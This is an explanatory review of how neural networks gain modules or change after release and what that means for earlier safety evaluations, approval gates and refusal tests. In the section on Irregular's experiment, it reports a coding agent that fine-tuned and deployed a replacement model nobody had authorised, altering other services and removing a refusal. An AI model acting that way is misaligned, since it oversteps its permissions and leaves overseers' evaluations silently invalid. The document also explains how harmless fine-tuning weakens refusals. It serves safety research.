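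A model can also gain experts each time it is trained on a new body of text. In *Lifelong Language Pretraining with Distribution-Specialized Experts*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on English web pages, then on text in other languages, and finally on online conversations. They increased the number of experts in each mixture layer from 16 to 28 and then 32. They started the new experts as copies of existing ones because random starting weights had worked poorly. They froze the old experts and their router rows but kept training the layers that all the text passes through, penalizing outputs that drifted from the old model's.

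The model still forgot a lot. Its score on English trivia questions fell from 33.7 to 26.8 after the second stage and 20.2 after the third, a total loss of 40%. A model without experts started from a lower score and lost 44% and 49% with two standard remedies for forgetting. Freezing the experts couldn't fully protect what the model had learned, because the shared layers changed the experts' inputs and new experts competed for the same tokens. The model grew during training, but a company could release a version after each stage.

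### Experts added between releases

An organisation can contribute a separately trained expert without sharing its data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model, and trains one on its own data while the other expert and the shared layers stay frozen. The owner also trains a router row for the new expert, starting from an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. To assemble the full model, engineers put the experts side by side and stack their router rows.

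Each new expert is trained alongside only the public expert, not the other new ones. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from each new expert's routing score, which raised the average test result from 45.8 to 46.7 in a version with four experts. Training alongside the frozen public expert made a much larger difference, as the average was 38.8 without it.

The largest version combined the public expert with seven others, trained on stand-ins for private collections such as news, code and mathematics. It had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token. It scored 52.4 on average, against 42.4 for the public model, and 48.5 on mathematics, against 8.2. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, it scored 70.8, compared with 68.7 for the public model. Testing each contributor's model alone would not have revealed that gain, because each of the seven models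 trained on just one of these collections scored below the public model.

Shi and colleagues made the eight-expert model by adding four experts to the four-expert one. When they fine-tuned the router after assembly, the mathematics score fell from 50.7 with four experts to 48.5 with eight, but when they didn't, it rose from 51.5 to 52.1. They used ten times as many questions per test for the larger model, so these differences may be noise.

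Engineers can even skip training the router. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, take several finished models that specialise in different subjects but share one architecture. They turn the models' feed-forward blocks, the parts that a mixture of experts normally duplicates, into experts and average the remaining weights. They then run sample texts through the network and calculate each layer's router directly:

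W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Each row of X is the list of numbers representing one token as it reaches the experts. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column for the token's subject and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives the weights that best predict Y from X, and the small number λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps those weights from becoming too large. To add an expert later, engineers add the new texts' contributions to XᵀX and XᵀY and solve the equation again, without reprocessing the old texts.

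This recalculation also changes the router weights of the old experts, because XᵀX pools the texts from every subject. A tester therefore can't assume that a method without training leaves existing parts unchanged. In FlexOlmo, the old experts' router weights stay the same unless someone fine-tunes the router afterwards.

When Fanì and Ersoy combined four 3-billion-parameter models without training a router, the result kept 96.8% of the specialists' performance on average. An earlier method that trains the router kept 76.9%. With 9-billion-parameter models the figure was 104%, in large part because the combination easily beat a poor mathematics specialist. On the other three subjects it averaged about 95%. As few as 20 labelled samples worked almost as well as 820. People still have to supply each finished specialist, so the model grows between releases, but the releases could follow one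 another very quickly.

### Low-rank adapters

Each expert that FlexOlmo adds has more than four billion parameters. An adapter can be thousands of times smaller. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a table of weights W frozen and adds the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + BA.

A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. In general, an adapter of rank r for a table with d_in columns and d_out rows has r(d_in + d_out) parameters (*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). The adapter in this example therefore has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many as W.

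Multiplying B by A gives a full table of 16.8 million numbers, so a small adapter can shift every weight in W. It can't shift them independently, because everything it contributes passes through 16 numbers, but its size is still a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour. Engineers usually start B at zero so that the adapter has no effect until training begins.

After training, engineers can keep the adapter separate or permanently add BA to W. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* that merging makes the model more efficient to run. Merging also returns the network to its original number of parameters, so a later count would show no growth. Separate adapters are easier to swap, but they accumulate, and the system needs a way to choose among them.

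In *MILE*, Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026) tried a simple way to choose an adapter. Their network labels objects in street scenes, and they trained one adapter each for clear days, fog, rain, snow and night. For each condition they stored a prototype, the average of its images' features as measured by a separate frozen network. For each new image, the program uses the adapter whose prototype is closest.

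After all five stages, the network still scored 71.2 out of 100 on clear days, against 63.3 for a network retrained on each condition in turn. Its average was 64.1, and telling it the true condition would have raised this only to 64.4. Old adapters and prototypes never change, but a new prototype can be closer to an old image than any old prototype is, and the image then goes to a different adapter. So this system has the router problem even though it has no trained router. Developers add these adapters when they have data for a new condition, so the growth happens between releases.

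### Adapters that another network writes

Training an adapter takes many passes over examples. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can produce an adapter in a single step. Once developers have trained the hypernetwork, a deployed system can use it to create adapters on demand without further training.

According to *PRISP* (2026), Text-to-LoRA (2025) uses a hypernetwork that reads a short description of a task and outputs the LoRA matrices A and B for each target layer. *SHINE* (2026), which presents a competing method, argues that this mainly changes a model's style or brings out abilities it already had. Giving the model new facts is harder, because the facts may contradict what it learned in training.

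Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter for a language model. During training, one copy of the language model answers questions with the document in its context. A second copy answers without the document but with the adapter that the hypernetwork made from it. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the two copies' answers as similar as possible. The trained hypernetwork can turn an unfamiliar document into an adapter in less than a second.

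With such adapters, a 2-billion-parameter model answered questions about short passages 82.5% as well as it did with the passage in its prompt. On one set of longer documents, it reached about 86%, and each adapter took 0.2 seconds to make. Ordinary training on 25 generated questions per document took almost eight minutes and reached 75%. For a long text, the hypernetwork makes one adapter per section and stacks them, so the number of added parameters grows with the document's length. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the adapted model may treat every later question as being about the document.

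In another of their experiments, they gave photographs to a model that can process images, and the hypernetwork turned that model's internal activity into adapters for a text-only model. With these adapters, the text-only model chose the right label out of ten 75% of the time, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had been trained on images. Testing the text-only model before it received the adapters would not have revealed this ability.

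In the newest work, the adapter changes while the model is attempting a task. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a task such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave of a simulated house. If the agent fails, a supervisor (either the same model or a stronger one) writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. A hypernetwork turns the agent's instructions and the latest feedback into an adapter, and the agent tries again. A 4-billion-parameter agent beat a method that only adds the feedback to the model's input by 13.9% in success rate on household tasks and 18.2% on online shopping.

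Here the model grows while in use, though so far only on benchmarks. The network doesn't get larger with every failure, because each adapter replaces the one before. Wen and colleagues also merged adapters from separate tasks into a lasting one, which helped with new tasks. The hypernetwork stays fixed, so anyone who keeps it and the written feedback can recreate any adapter.

Other designs generate weights even more often. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* describes a hypernetwork that generates a new weight update for every query. *MoEGen* (2026) combines this idea with a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a short code rather than a block of weights. A router picks codes for each input, and a hypernetwork turns them into an adapter. A service built this way could run with different weights for each query, and an overseer couldn't detect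 this by counting its stored parameters.

The words "router" and "adapter" don't always refer to weights. In *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorts an agent's past experience into groups and creates new groups as unfamiliar problems arrive. A component called the Context Memory Adapter then adds the relevant experience to the agent's input. The system accumulates memory while in use, but the parameters of the agent's network don't change.

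### Models that write their own training data

A model can also influence its own weights by choosing what it trains on. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as an executable procedure by which a system intends to change itself to do better at a task. This could in principle be any program, but in practice researchers let the model write training data and settings, which a fixed training procedure then uses to update the weights.

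The best-known example is SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A program trains an adapter on those statements, then tests the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the statements that led to the best answers, so over time it writes material that is easier to learn from.

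The model in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and at first answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. Training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7% before the reinforcement learning and 47.0% after it. The result with statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was slightly lower, at 46.3%. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages together, the model reached 43.8%.

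A smaller model also chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, including how to vary the examples and how fast to learn. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. But this test used only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

In SEAL, the model controls what an update contains but not when it happens, because every new passage triggers one. The reinforcement learning also requires questions with known answers for each passage, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply. The model learns to write good self-edits during this training and could keep writing them after deployment. It would gain parameters if the adapters were kept, but not if they were merged into its existing weights.

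Zweiger and colleagues simulated continued use by giving the model one passage at a time and updating it on each. After every update, they tested it on all the earlier passages. Its scores gradually declined as the updates accumulated, even though the model had written the training data for each update itself.

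## What remains true of an earlier evaluation after a module is added?

An evaluation tests one input-output function, the function f that the network computes. Evaluators choose some inputs, run them through f and score the outputs. They also make some effort to draw out what the network can do, perhaps by writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing many attempts or giving the network extra training. A result means little without a description of the inputs and the effort.

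Suppose a model refuses all 288 harmful requests in a test. If these are a random sample of the harmful requests that people will make, the evaluators can be about 95% confident that the model complies with no more than 1% of such requests (a common rule of thumb estimates this limit as 3 divided by the number of tests). They have learned much less about how the model responds to a user who rewords a refused request fifty times, because the test didn't include repeated attempts like this.

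Adding a module changes the function the system computes from f to f′. The earlier evaluation results still hold only where f′ behaves like f, which depends on how the module connects to the network.

### Insertion, new paths and joint training

After a function-preserving insertion, the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input x (f′(x) = f(x)). Until the next training step, every earlier result about the network's outputs still holds, and repeating the tests would reveal nothing new.

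If engineers freeze the old parts and add a new path beside them, the old results still hold for any input that goes entirely through the old path. This is easy to establish in a progressive network, because the old columns never change and someone chooses a column for each task. In a system that selects paths automatically, evaluators can rerun the old test inputs and record only which path each one takes. They need to retest only the inputs whose path has changed.

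This is harder in a language model with a mixture of experts, because the router chooses again for every token in every layer. A request of 100 tokens in a model with 32 such layers involves 3,200 choices. If the new expert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen each time, the chance that the request never uses it is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The real share of such requests is probably higher, because a new expert tends to attract particular kinds of text, so the choices aren't independent. Using the new expert once may also make no difference to the answer. But evaluators can't assume that a rarely used expert leaves most requests unaffected.

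Every input passes through an ordinary low-rank adapter, so the adapted function f′ can differ from the tested function f on any input. For an evaluation, this is the same as training the old and new parts together, except that removing the adapter restores f.

After joint training, the earlier results describe a predecessor of the current system. They may still be good evidence about the current system, since a short round of training often leaves most behaviour unchanged. The strength of that evidence depends on the behaviour, and evaluators have to test to find out.

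| Claim in the old evaluation | Function-preserving insertion, before further training | Old parts frozen, new path added | Old and new parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system performs well at X | Holds | Holds for inputs that stay on the old path | Describes the predecessor; the system may have forgotten some of X |
| The system refuses X | Holds | Holds for requests that stay on the old path | Describes the predecessor; refusals can weaken even if the training data are harmless |
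| The system cannot do X | Holds, unless the evaluators' effort included training | Holds for the old path but not for the system, because nobody has tested the new path | Describes a predecessor with less training and less room to learn |

Good performance is usually measured as an average. If 5% of a test's questions go through the new module, the score can change by at most five percentage points. The same limit applies to a refusal rate, but it is less reassuring there because a person who wants harmful help can search for requests that go through the module.

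### Why "cannot" is the most fragile claim

A claim that a system cannot do something within a stated amount of effort is refuted by a single success within that effort, whatever the input or method. Adding a module makes such a success more likely because the network can then learn more.

A network with one neuron that computes y = relu(x) outputs zero for all negative inputs. It can't compute the absolute value of x, which is 1 for both 1 and −1. Training can't fix this, because a single neuron of this kind always outputs zero on one side or the other. This is a proof, so it is stronger than anything an evaluator could learn by testing.

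Now add a second neuron with an outgoing weight v:

y = relu(x) + v·relu(−x)

While v is zero, the output is the same as before for every x. Suppose we then train v on one example, x = −1 with a target of 1. The output for this example is v, so the squared error is (v − 1)², and each training step moves v closer to 1. When v reaches 1, the network computes the absolute value of every number. Its outputs for positive inputs never changed, so an evaluator who tested only those would get the same scores as before. The proof about the one-neuron network is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the network now in use.

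The example also explains the exception in the table. Evaluators sometimes train a model on a dangerous task to see whether it can learn the task. If they did this separately to the networks from before and after the insertion, the results could differ, even though the two networks give identical answers to every question.

The larger network can compute everything the smaller one could, since it can keep its new weights at zero. Adding structure therefore never shrinks the set of possible abilities, although training may fail to find the new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues calculated that a network of fixed size also tends to run out of capacity for new learning. This accidentally limits how far the network can move from the tested version, and growth removes that limit.

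A finding that the text-only model cannot label photographs would have been overturned in this way once the model had adapters. Learning can do the same even without growth. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, for example, became better at mathematics by editing its existing weights. Another method, *SIA-W*, first improves an agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and programs around the model, and then updates the model's weights using feedback from the task. On a legal benchmark, adding the weight updates raised the score by 16 percentage points compared with improving the scaffold alone. An evaluator who had tried hard to find the best prompts and tools but left the weights frozen would have underestimated what this system could do. Both experiments measured ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones, so they don't show how quickly a dangerous ability would appear.

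Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for an inability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes a test of whether it can generate malware because it refuses to. If it later learns to refuse less, the supposed inability disappears, even though the model has learned nothing about malware. The same assistant might also learn new ways to exploit software from months of conversations with security researchers. The original results would then be wrong about both its willingness and its knowledge, and evaluators would need separate tests to tell which had changed.

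### Refusals after harmless training

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model, which means training it further on ordinary data to suit a particular use. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Training adjusted only an added low-rank adapter in 120 of these versions and changed all the weights in the other 18.

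The five training collections were harmless: two contained general instructions and answers, one programming tasks, one mathematics word problems and one medical examination questions. Cao and colleagues trained each adapter on only 1,600 examples. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether it complied. A second judge from a different model family matched the first judge's verdict on compliance for 98.7% of the answers from the versions with adapters.

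Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, originally complied with two of the 288 requests (0.7%). After training on general instructions or programming tasks, it complied with 34% to 59% of them. Compliance in one version of Ministral-8B rose from 24% to 92%. Changing all the weights did more damage than adding an adapter, with compliance between 41% and 84% in the two models that Cao and colleagues tried.

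Compliance depended heavily on the kind of training data. After training on mathematics or medical questions, Llama complied with at most 1.4% of the requests. Most of the other models also kept refusing after training on these two collections, but mathematics raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points. The other models' results would have given a developer no reason to expect this increase.

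Results also differ between studies of the same model and data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics collection substantially weakened its safety. Differences in the training settings or the safety tests could explain the disagreement. Either way, knowing that a model was trained only on school mathematics isn't enough to show that an old refusal result still holds.

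Even repeating the same update can give a different result. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The three versions typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. In 4 of 40 combinations trained with adapters, some runs exceeded the 10-point mark and others didn't. If a company trains a separate adapter for each customer, a good result for one adapter doesn't show that the next is safe, even if both were trained the same way.

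These figures measure willingness more than ability. The judges decided whether an answer provided the requested help, and answers were limited to 128 tokens. A model that has started to answer a dangerous question may still answer it badly. But an evaluation that relied on refusals would be out of date for most of the 138 versions.

### Whether the model still recognises a harmful request

A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

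At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well on all 138 versions as on the originals. Even the models that complied with most harmful requests carried the information that the requests were harmful. At the last token before the answer, which is part of the markers that hand the turn to the model, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. With the original cut-off, the probe now missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests.

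At the second point, the more a version's compliance rose, the less separation remained. The rank correlation across all the versions was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. At the first point, there was almost no relationship.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived. Running such checks on every batch of updates could take fewer resources than testing behaviour and might give earlier warning. But a check at the end of the request would have flagged none of the 84 weakened versions. A check just before the answer would have been much more useful, though it would need a carefully chosen threshold because some change at that point is normal. Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe for an irrelevant property, whether a request was longer than usual. Even in versions that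 kept their refusals, this probe lost over a quarter of its separation just before the answer.

A working probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. Cao and colleagues say that "decodable" describes what the network's activity contains, not how the network reaches its answer. So the intact readings at the end of the request don't show that the model will refuse.

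### Where harmful requests go after fine-tuning

In a mixture of experts, a refusal also depends on which experts process the request. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that harmful requests consistently activate particular "safety-critical" experts. Without those experts, a model becomes much less safe even though no weight has changed. An expert can therefore stop protecting the system after an update that leaves it unchanged, because the requests it used to handle now go to other experts.

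Kim and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call safety routing drift. For one harmful request in one layer, it is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share that the original router gave to expert i, and qᵢ is its share after fine-tuning. If nothing has changed, D is zero. If two experts' shares move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, D is 0.19. If they swap places, it is 0.83.

Researchers fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models on 5,500 harmless instructions and tracked the drift during training. The drift grew steadily, and unsafe answers rose with it across the models. Both effects were much larger when the data included harmful examples.

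This correlation doesn't establish that the routing caused the unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, provides better evidence. Periodically during training, it penalises the model for routing a set of 100 harmful requests differently from the original model. In one model trained on data that included harmful examples, 5% of answers were unsafe with SafeMoE, compared with 62% with ordinary training, and training took only about 2% longer. The protection was weaker on another task, with 17% unsafe answers instead of 64%. SafeMoE also worked when training could change every weight, including those of the safety-critical experts (2% instead of 58%). Routing therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the penalty can also change the layers that feed the router, so it may not work through routing alone.

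None of these models gained an expert, but the same measure would apply if one did. If a new expert took a 31% share in some layer, and the old experts split the rest in the same proportions as before, D would be −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. An evaluator could compute D for a list of harmful requests as soon as the expert was attached, before the model answered any of them.

Freezing the router and the experts isn't enough either. Cao and colleagues attached adapters to only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, in one of the models they tested, a mixture of experts. Compliance with harmful requests still rose from 0.7% to between 11% and 22% in 9 of the model's 15 versions. The experts and the router kept their weights but received altered inputs.

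### An agent that changed the model under other services

In the cases so far, somebody knew that an update had taken place and could have repeated the tests. That isn't guaranteed when an agent retrains its own model unprompted, as in Irregular's experiment. There, one copy of the model ran the coding agent and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies were loaded from the same checkpoint.

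The application translated plain-language requests into a query language that Irregular had invented for the purpose. It initially scored 0% on held-out test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version.

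The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. This changed both the model behind the application and the model that would run future copies of the agent. The agent was in effect trying to overturn a "cannot" result, the score of 0%, and the most direct way to do so also changed the model that every other result described.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested training. They were less reliable at carrying the whole update through to deployment.

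Irregular also demonstrated two side effects of such updates. In one demonstration, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. A team that tested only whether the application now translated queries correctly would have missed both changes.

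This was a controlled experiment in which Irregular gave the agent everything it needed to replace the model, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real companies. It does show that an operator can have an accurate evaluation report without knowing that it no longer applies. Training a model and deploying one are both ordinary engineering tasks. As Irregular points out, an agent with permission for each may combine them into a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

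### When safety training is no longer the last change

Towards the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators then test the result. If the weights stay frozen after that, only another deliberate update can undo the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, calls this the last-mover advantage of safety measures and argues that continual learning removes it.

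Learning after release acts as another phase of training with a different objective, which is to do well at the system's job. Developers can leave examples that reward bad behaviour out of their own training runs, but they have much less control over what a system encounters at work. The essay compares this to people whose jobs change them, such as employees who become less honest about their time because they are paid by the billable hour. An AI sales assistant that learns from completed sales could become more manipulative in the same way, even if its original training had discouraged this.

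Learning after deployment can also weaken protections from much earlier in training. Some developers filter dangerous material out of a model's initial training text so that it never acquires certain knowledge. This supports a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability only while the model has no other way to learn the material. A system that learns in use may come across it later. Developers could also filter what the system learns after release, but a malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a single suspicious file of training data.

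Testing the learned system in advance is also difficult. Evaluators can put a frozen model through thousands of artificial situations before release. To do the same for an agent with months of experience, they would need to give it a realistic history. They could write a memory of the right length, but it is much harder to imitate how one event leads to another over months of real work. Regular tests on the deployed version avoid this problem, though they would probably be expensive, according to the essay.

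The essay replies that the danger depends heavily on the kind of update. It is "cautiously optimistic" that tests without a simulated history will be enough when a system learns by writing text and can't move far from the tested version. People can read and delete this text, and they can also filter what the system kept. For changes to the weights, the essay suggests that before each new release, companies could repeat some of the training that shapes a model's character. Safety training would then be the most recent training again, at least until the next round of learning, but the result would be a new checkpoint whose refusals nobody had measured.

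Limiting the size of weight changes is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because a small amount of training can have a large effect. Cao and colleagues examined intermediate checkpoints from the runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 of the 200 training steps, covering 200 harmless examples, compliance with harmful requests had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. Limiting the number of examples or the size of an adapter would therefore not by itself keep an old refusal result valid.

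## Why can a series of approved changes end somewhere nobody would have approved?

Few companies can repeat a full evaluation for every update. The rest can use an approval gate, a test that a proposed change must pass before it reaches users. Cursor, for example, checks that nothing has become significantly worse in a new version of Composer.

Even if a gate like this makes no mistakes, the system can become much worse, because the small losses the gate permits add up. Real gates do make mistakes, and the risk of at least one grows with every test. A system that keeps growing may also become flexible enough to do well on the test data without learning anything that applies to other data. Statisticians have proposed remedies for all of these problems, and some of the earliest were for medical software.

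### Small losses that add up

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving changes to diagnostic software. US regulators were considering letting companies update such software without a new review each time. This software is often scored on sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

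Under their acceptability rule, an update may replace a version if no score is worse by more than a set margin ε and at least one score is better:

new score ≥ old score − ε for every measure, and new score > old score for at least one.

The margin allows a company to release a version that finds many more ill people at the cost of a few extra false alarms.

Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the margin is 0.02. Each update lowers sensitivity by 0.015 and raises specificity by 0.001. The gate measures both scores exactly.

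| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0.800 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.885 | 0.801 | Passes | Passes |
| Update 2 | 0.870 | 0.802 | Passes | Fails |
| Update 20 | 0.600 | 0.820 | Passes | Fails |

If the gate compares each update with the version in use, all twenty pass. Out of 1,000 ill people, the original program misses 100 and the last version misses 400, in exchange for 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy people. A gate that compared each update with the original would have stopped the decline at the second update, by which point the total loss of 0.03 exceeds the margin.

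Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Regulators can approve a new drug if a trial shows that it isn't much worse than an existing one. If every trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the drugs can get steadily worse even though every trial succeeds.

The decline can affect every score at once. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the margin was 0.05. Each proposed update lowered one score by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both scores by 0.0125, although each update satisfied the rule.

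Feng and colleagues compared several policies. The fixed policy keeps the first version forever. The resetting policy tests each update against the version in use, and the baseline policy tests it against the original. The error-controlled policy tests it against every version approved so far, so each score must come within the margin of the best value any approved version has reached. It also limits the expected number of wrong approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. The table gives the sensitivity at the end of three simulations.

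| Proposed updates | Fixed | Resetting | Baseline | Error-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly get worse | 0.788 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Improve, then alternately get worse and improve | 0.697 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.799 |
| Learn from more and more data | 0.574 | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.952 |

When the updates slowly got worse, the resetting policy approved about nine of them over 200 time steps, and the program lost seven points of sensitivity. The error-controlled policy approved about one. The baseline policy also prevented most of this loss, but it did badly when the updates alternated. It requires each update to meet only the original program's standard, so a program that has improved a lot can later lose much of that improvement. Freezing the program prevented bad updates but ruled out large gains, especially when new versions could learn from more data.

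When every proposed update was a large improvement, the error-controlled policy took longer than the resetting policy to approve them, and its sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run, compared with 0.771. Feng and colleagues also found that the error-controlled policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

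### When the population changes

These results depend on the patients staying much the same. In a further simulation, the patient population changed so that the proposed updates looked better than the current version at some times and worse at others, but were worse on average. Sensitivity averaged 0.69 under the error-controlled policy and 0.71 under the fixed one. The error-controlled policy was approving updates using data that no longer described the current patients.

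Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to solve this by letting the software abstain, which means it makes no prediction and incurs a fixed cost, such as that of having a doctor decide. The method runs several approval policies side by side, including one that always abstains. After each batch of data, it multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λL), where L is the policy's average loss on the batch and λ determines how fast the weights change.

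In the simulations, λ averaged 1.6. If one policy loses 0.1 at every step and another loses 0.3, the ratio of the better policy's weight to the other's grows by a factor of exp(1.6 × 0.2), or 1.38, each time. If they start with equal weights, the better one has 96% of the total after ten steps.

Feng proved that this method can keep the average loss below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin. The proof requires the population to change gradually, meaning no model's expected loss differs from its recent average by more than a known amount.

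Feng tested the method in four simulated settings. In the harshest, the population shifted every time a standard statistical test approved an update. In another, it shifted slightly but often. The population was stable in the other two, with mostly good updates in one and mostly bad ones in the other. No fixed policy was best in every setting, but a version of the method that combined 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed ones in each.

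The first task was to predict, from ten years of intensive-care records, which patients would die in hospital. A frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08, but accepting every update without testing did slightly better, at 0.075. The second task was to predict the rating of a Yelp review from its text. A frozen model's loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated statistical tests gave the lowest loss, and Feng's method came close.

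The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so it allows a very bad month if the other months are good. The method also needs correct answers for a new sample of cases at every step, and someone has to handle the cases where the software abstains.

### Small chances of error that add up

A gate usually tests a change on a sample, so a useless change can pass by luck. In a test at the 5% level, this happens at most 5% of the time. If a developer proposes 20 useless changes, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a new version every five hours, Composer would reach its twentieth test in just over four days.

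The usual remedy is an error budget, which divides one overall 5% risk among all the tests. For a series with no fixed end, the level for test t can be

αₜ = 0.05 / (t(t + 1)).

This gives 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and 0.0042 for the third. Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), most terms cancel when we add the levels, and the total after n tests is 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which never reaches 0.05. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the 5% limit holds even if the tests aren't independent.

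Later tests become very strict, and the twentieth is allowed an error probability α of only 0.00012. A simple test compares the old and new versions on n examples and approves the change if the average gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). With 200 examples, an update needs a measured gain of 19 percentage points to pass the first test and 30 to pass the twentieth. With 20,000 examples, it needs 1.9 points for the first and 3.0 for the twentieth.

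*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies such a budget to self-improving systems. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks, so Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead. For each attempt, the gate freezes the candidate and reserves the next part of the budget before collecting test results. That part is used up even if the attempt fails.

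The gate provably keeps the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement below the total budget. If the scoring method and the source of test data stay the same, the true score therefore never falls, with 95% probability. Because the gate doesn't allow small losses, it also prevents the kind of decline in the diagnostic example, at least for the one score it measures.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method for computing integrals. A policy that accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such changes and reached a success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the first policy, but it used about nine times as much test data. Testing each change at the ordinary 5% significance level also avoided such changes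 in this experiment, and it used slightly less data than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

The budget made more difference in simulations with random effects. With ordinary 5% tests, between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs included a false approval, compared with at most 0.2% under the budget. But nearly all the false approvals it prevented were of changes with no effect, rather than harmful changes. It also let through slightly fewer useful changes and required more data.

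Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 newly drawn test images, and the gate installed it. Further training produced a second candidate that gained 0.43 points on the images used to select it. On newly drawn images, it corrected 401 of the installed version's errors but made 405 new ones, and the gate rejected it.

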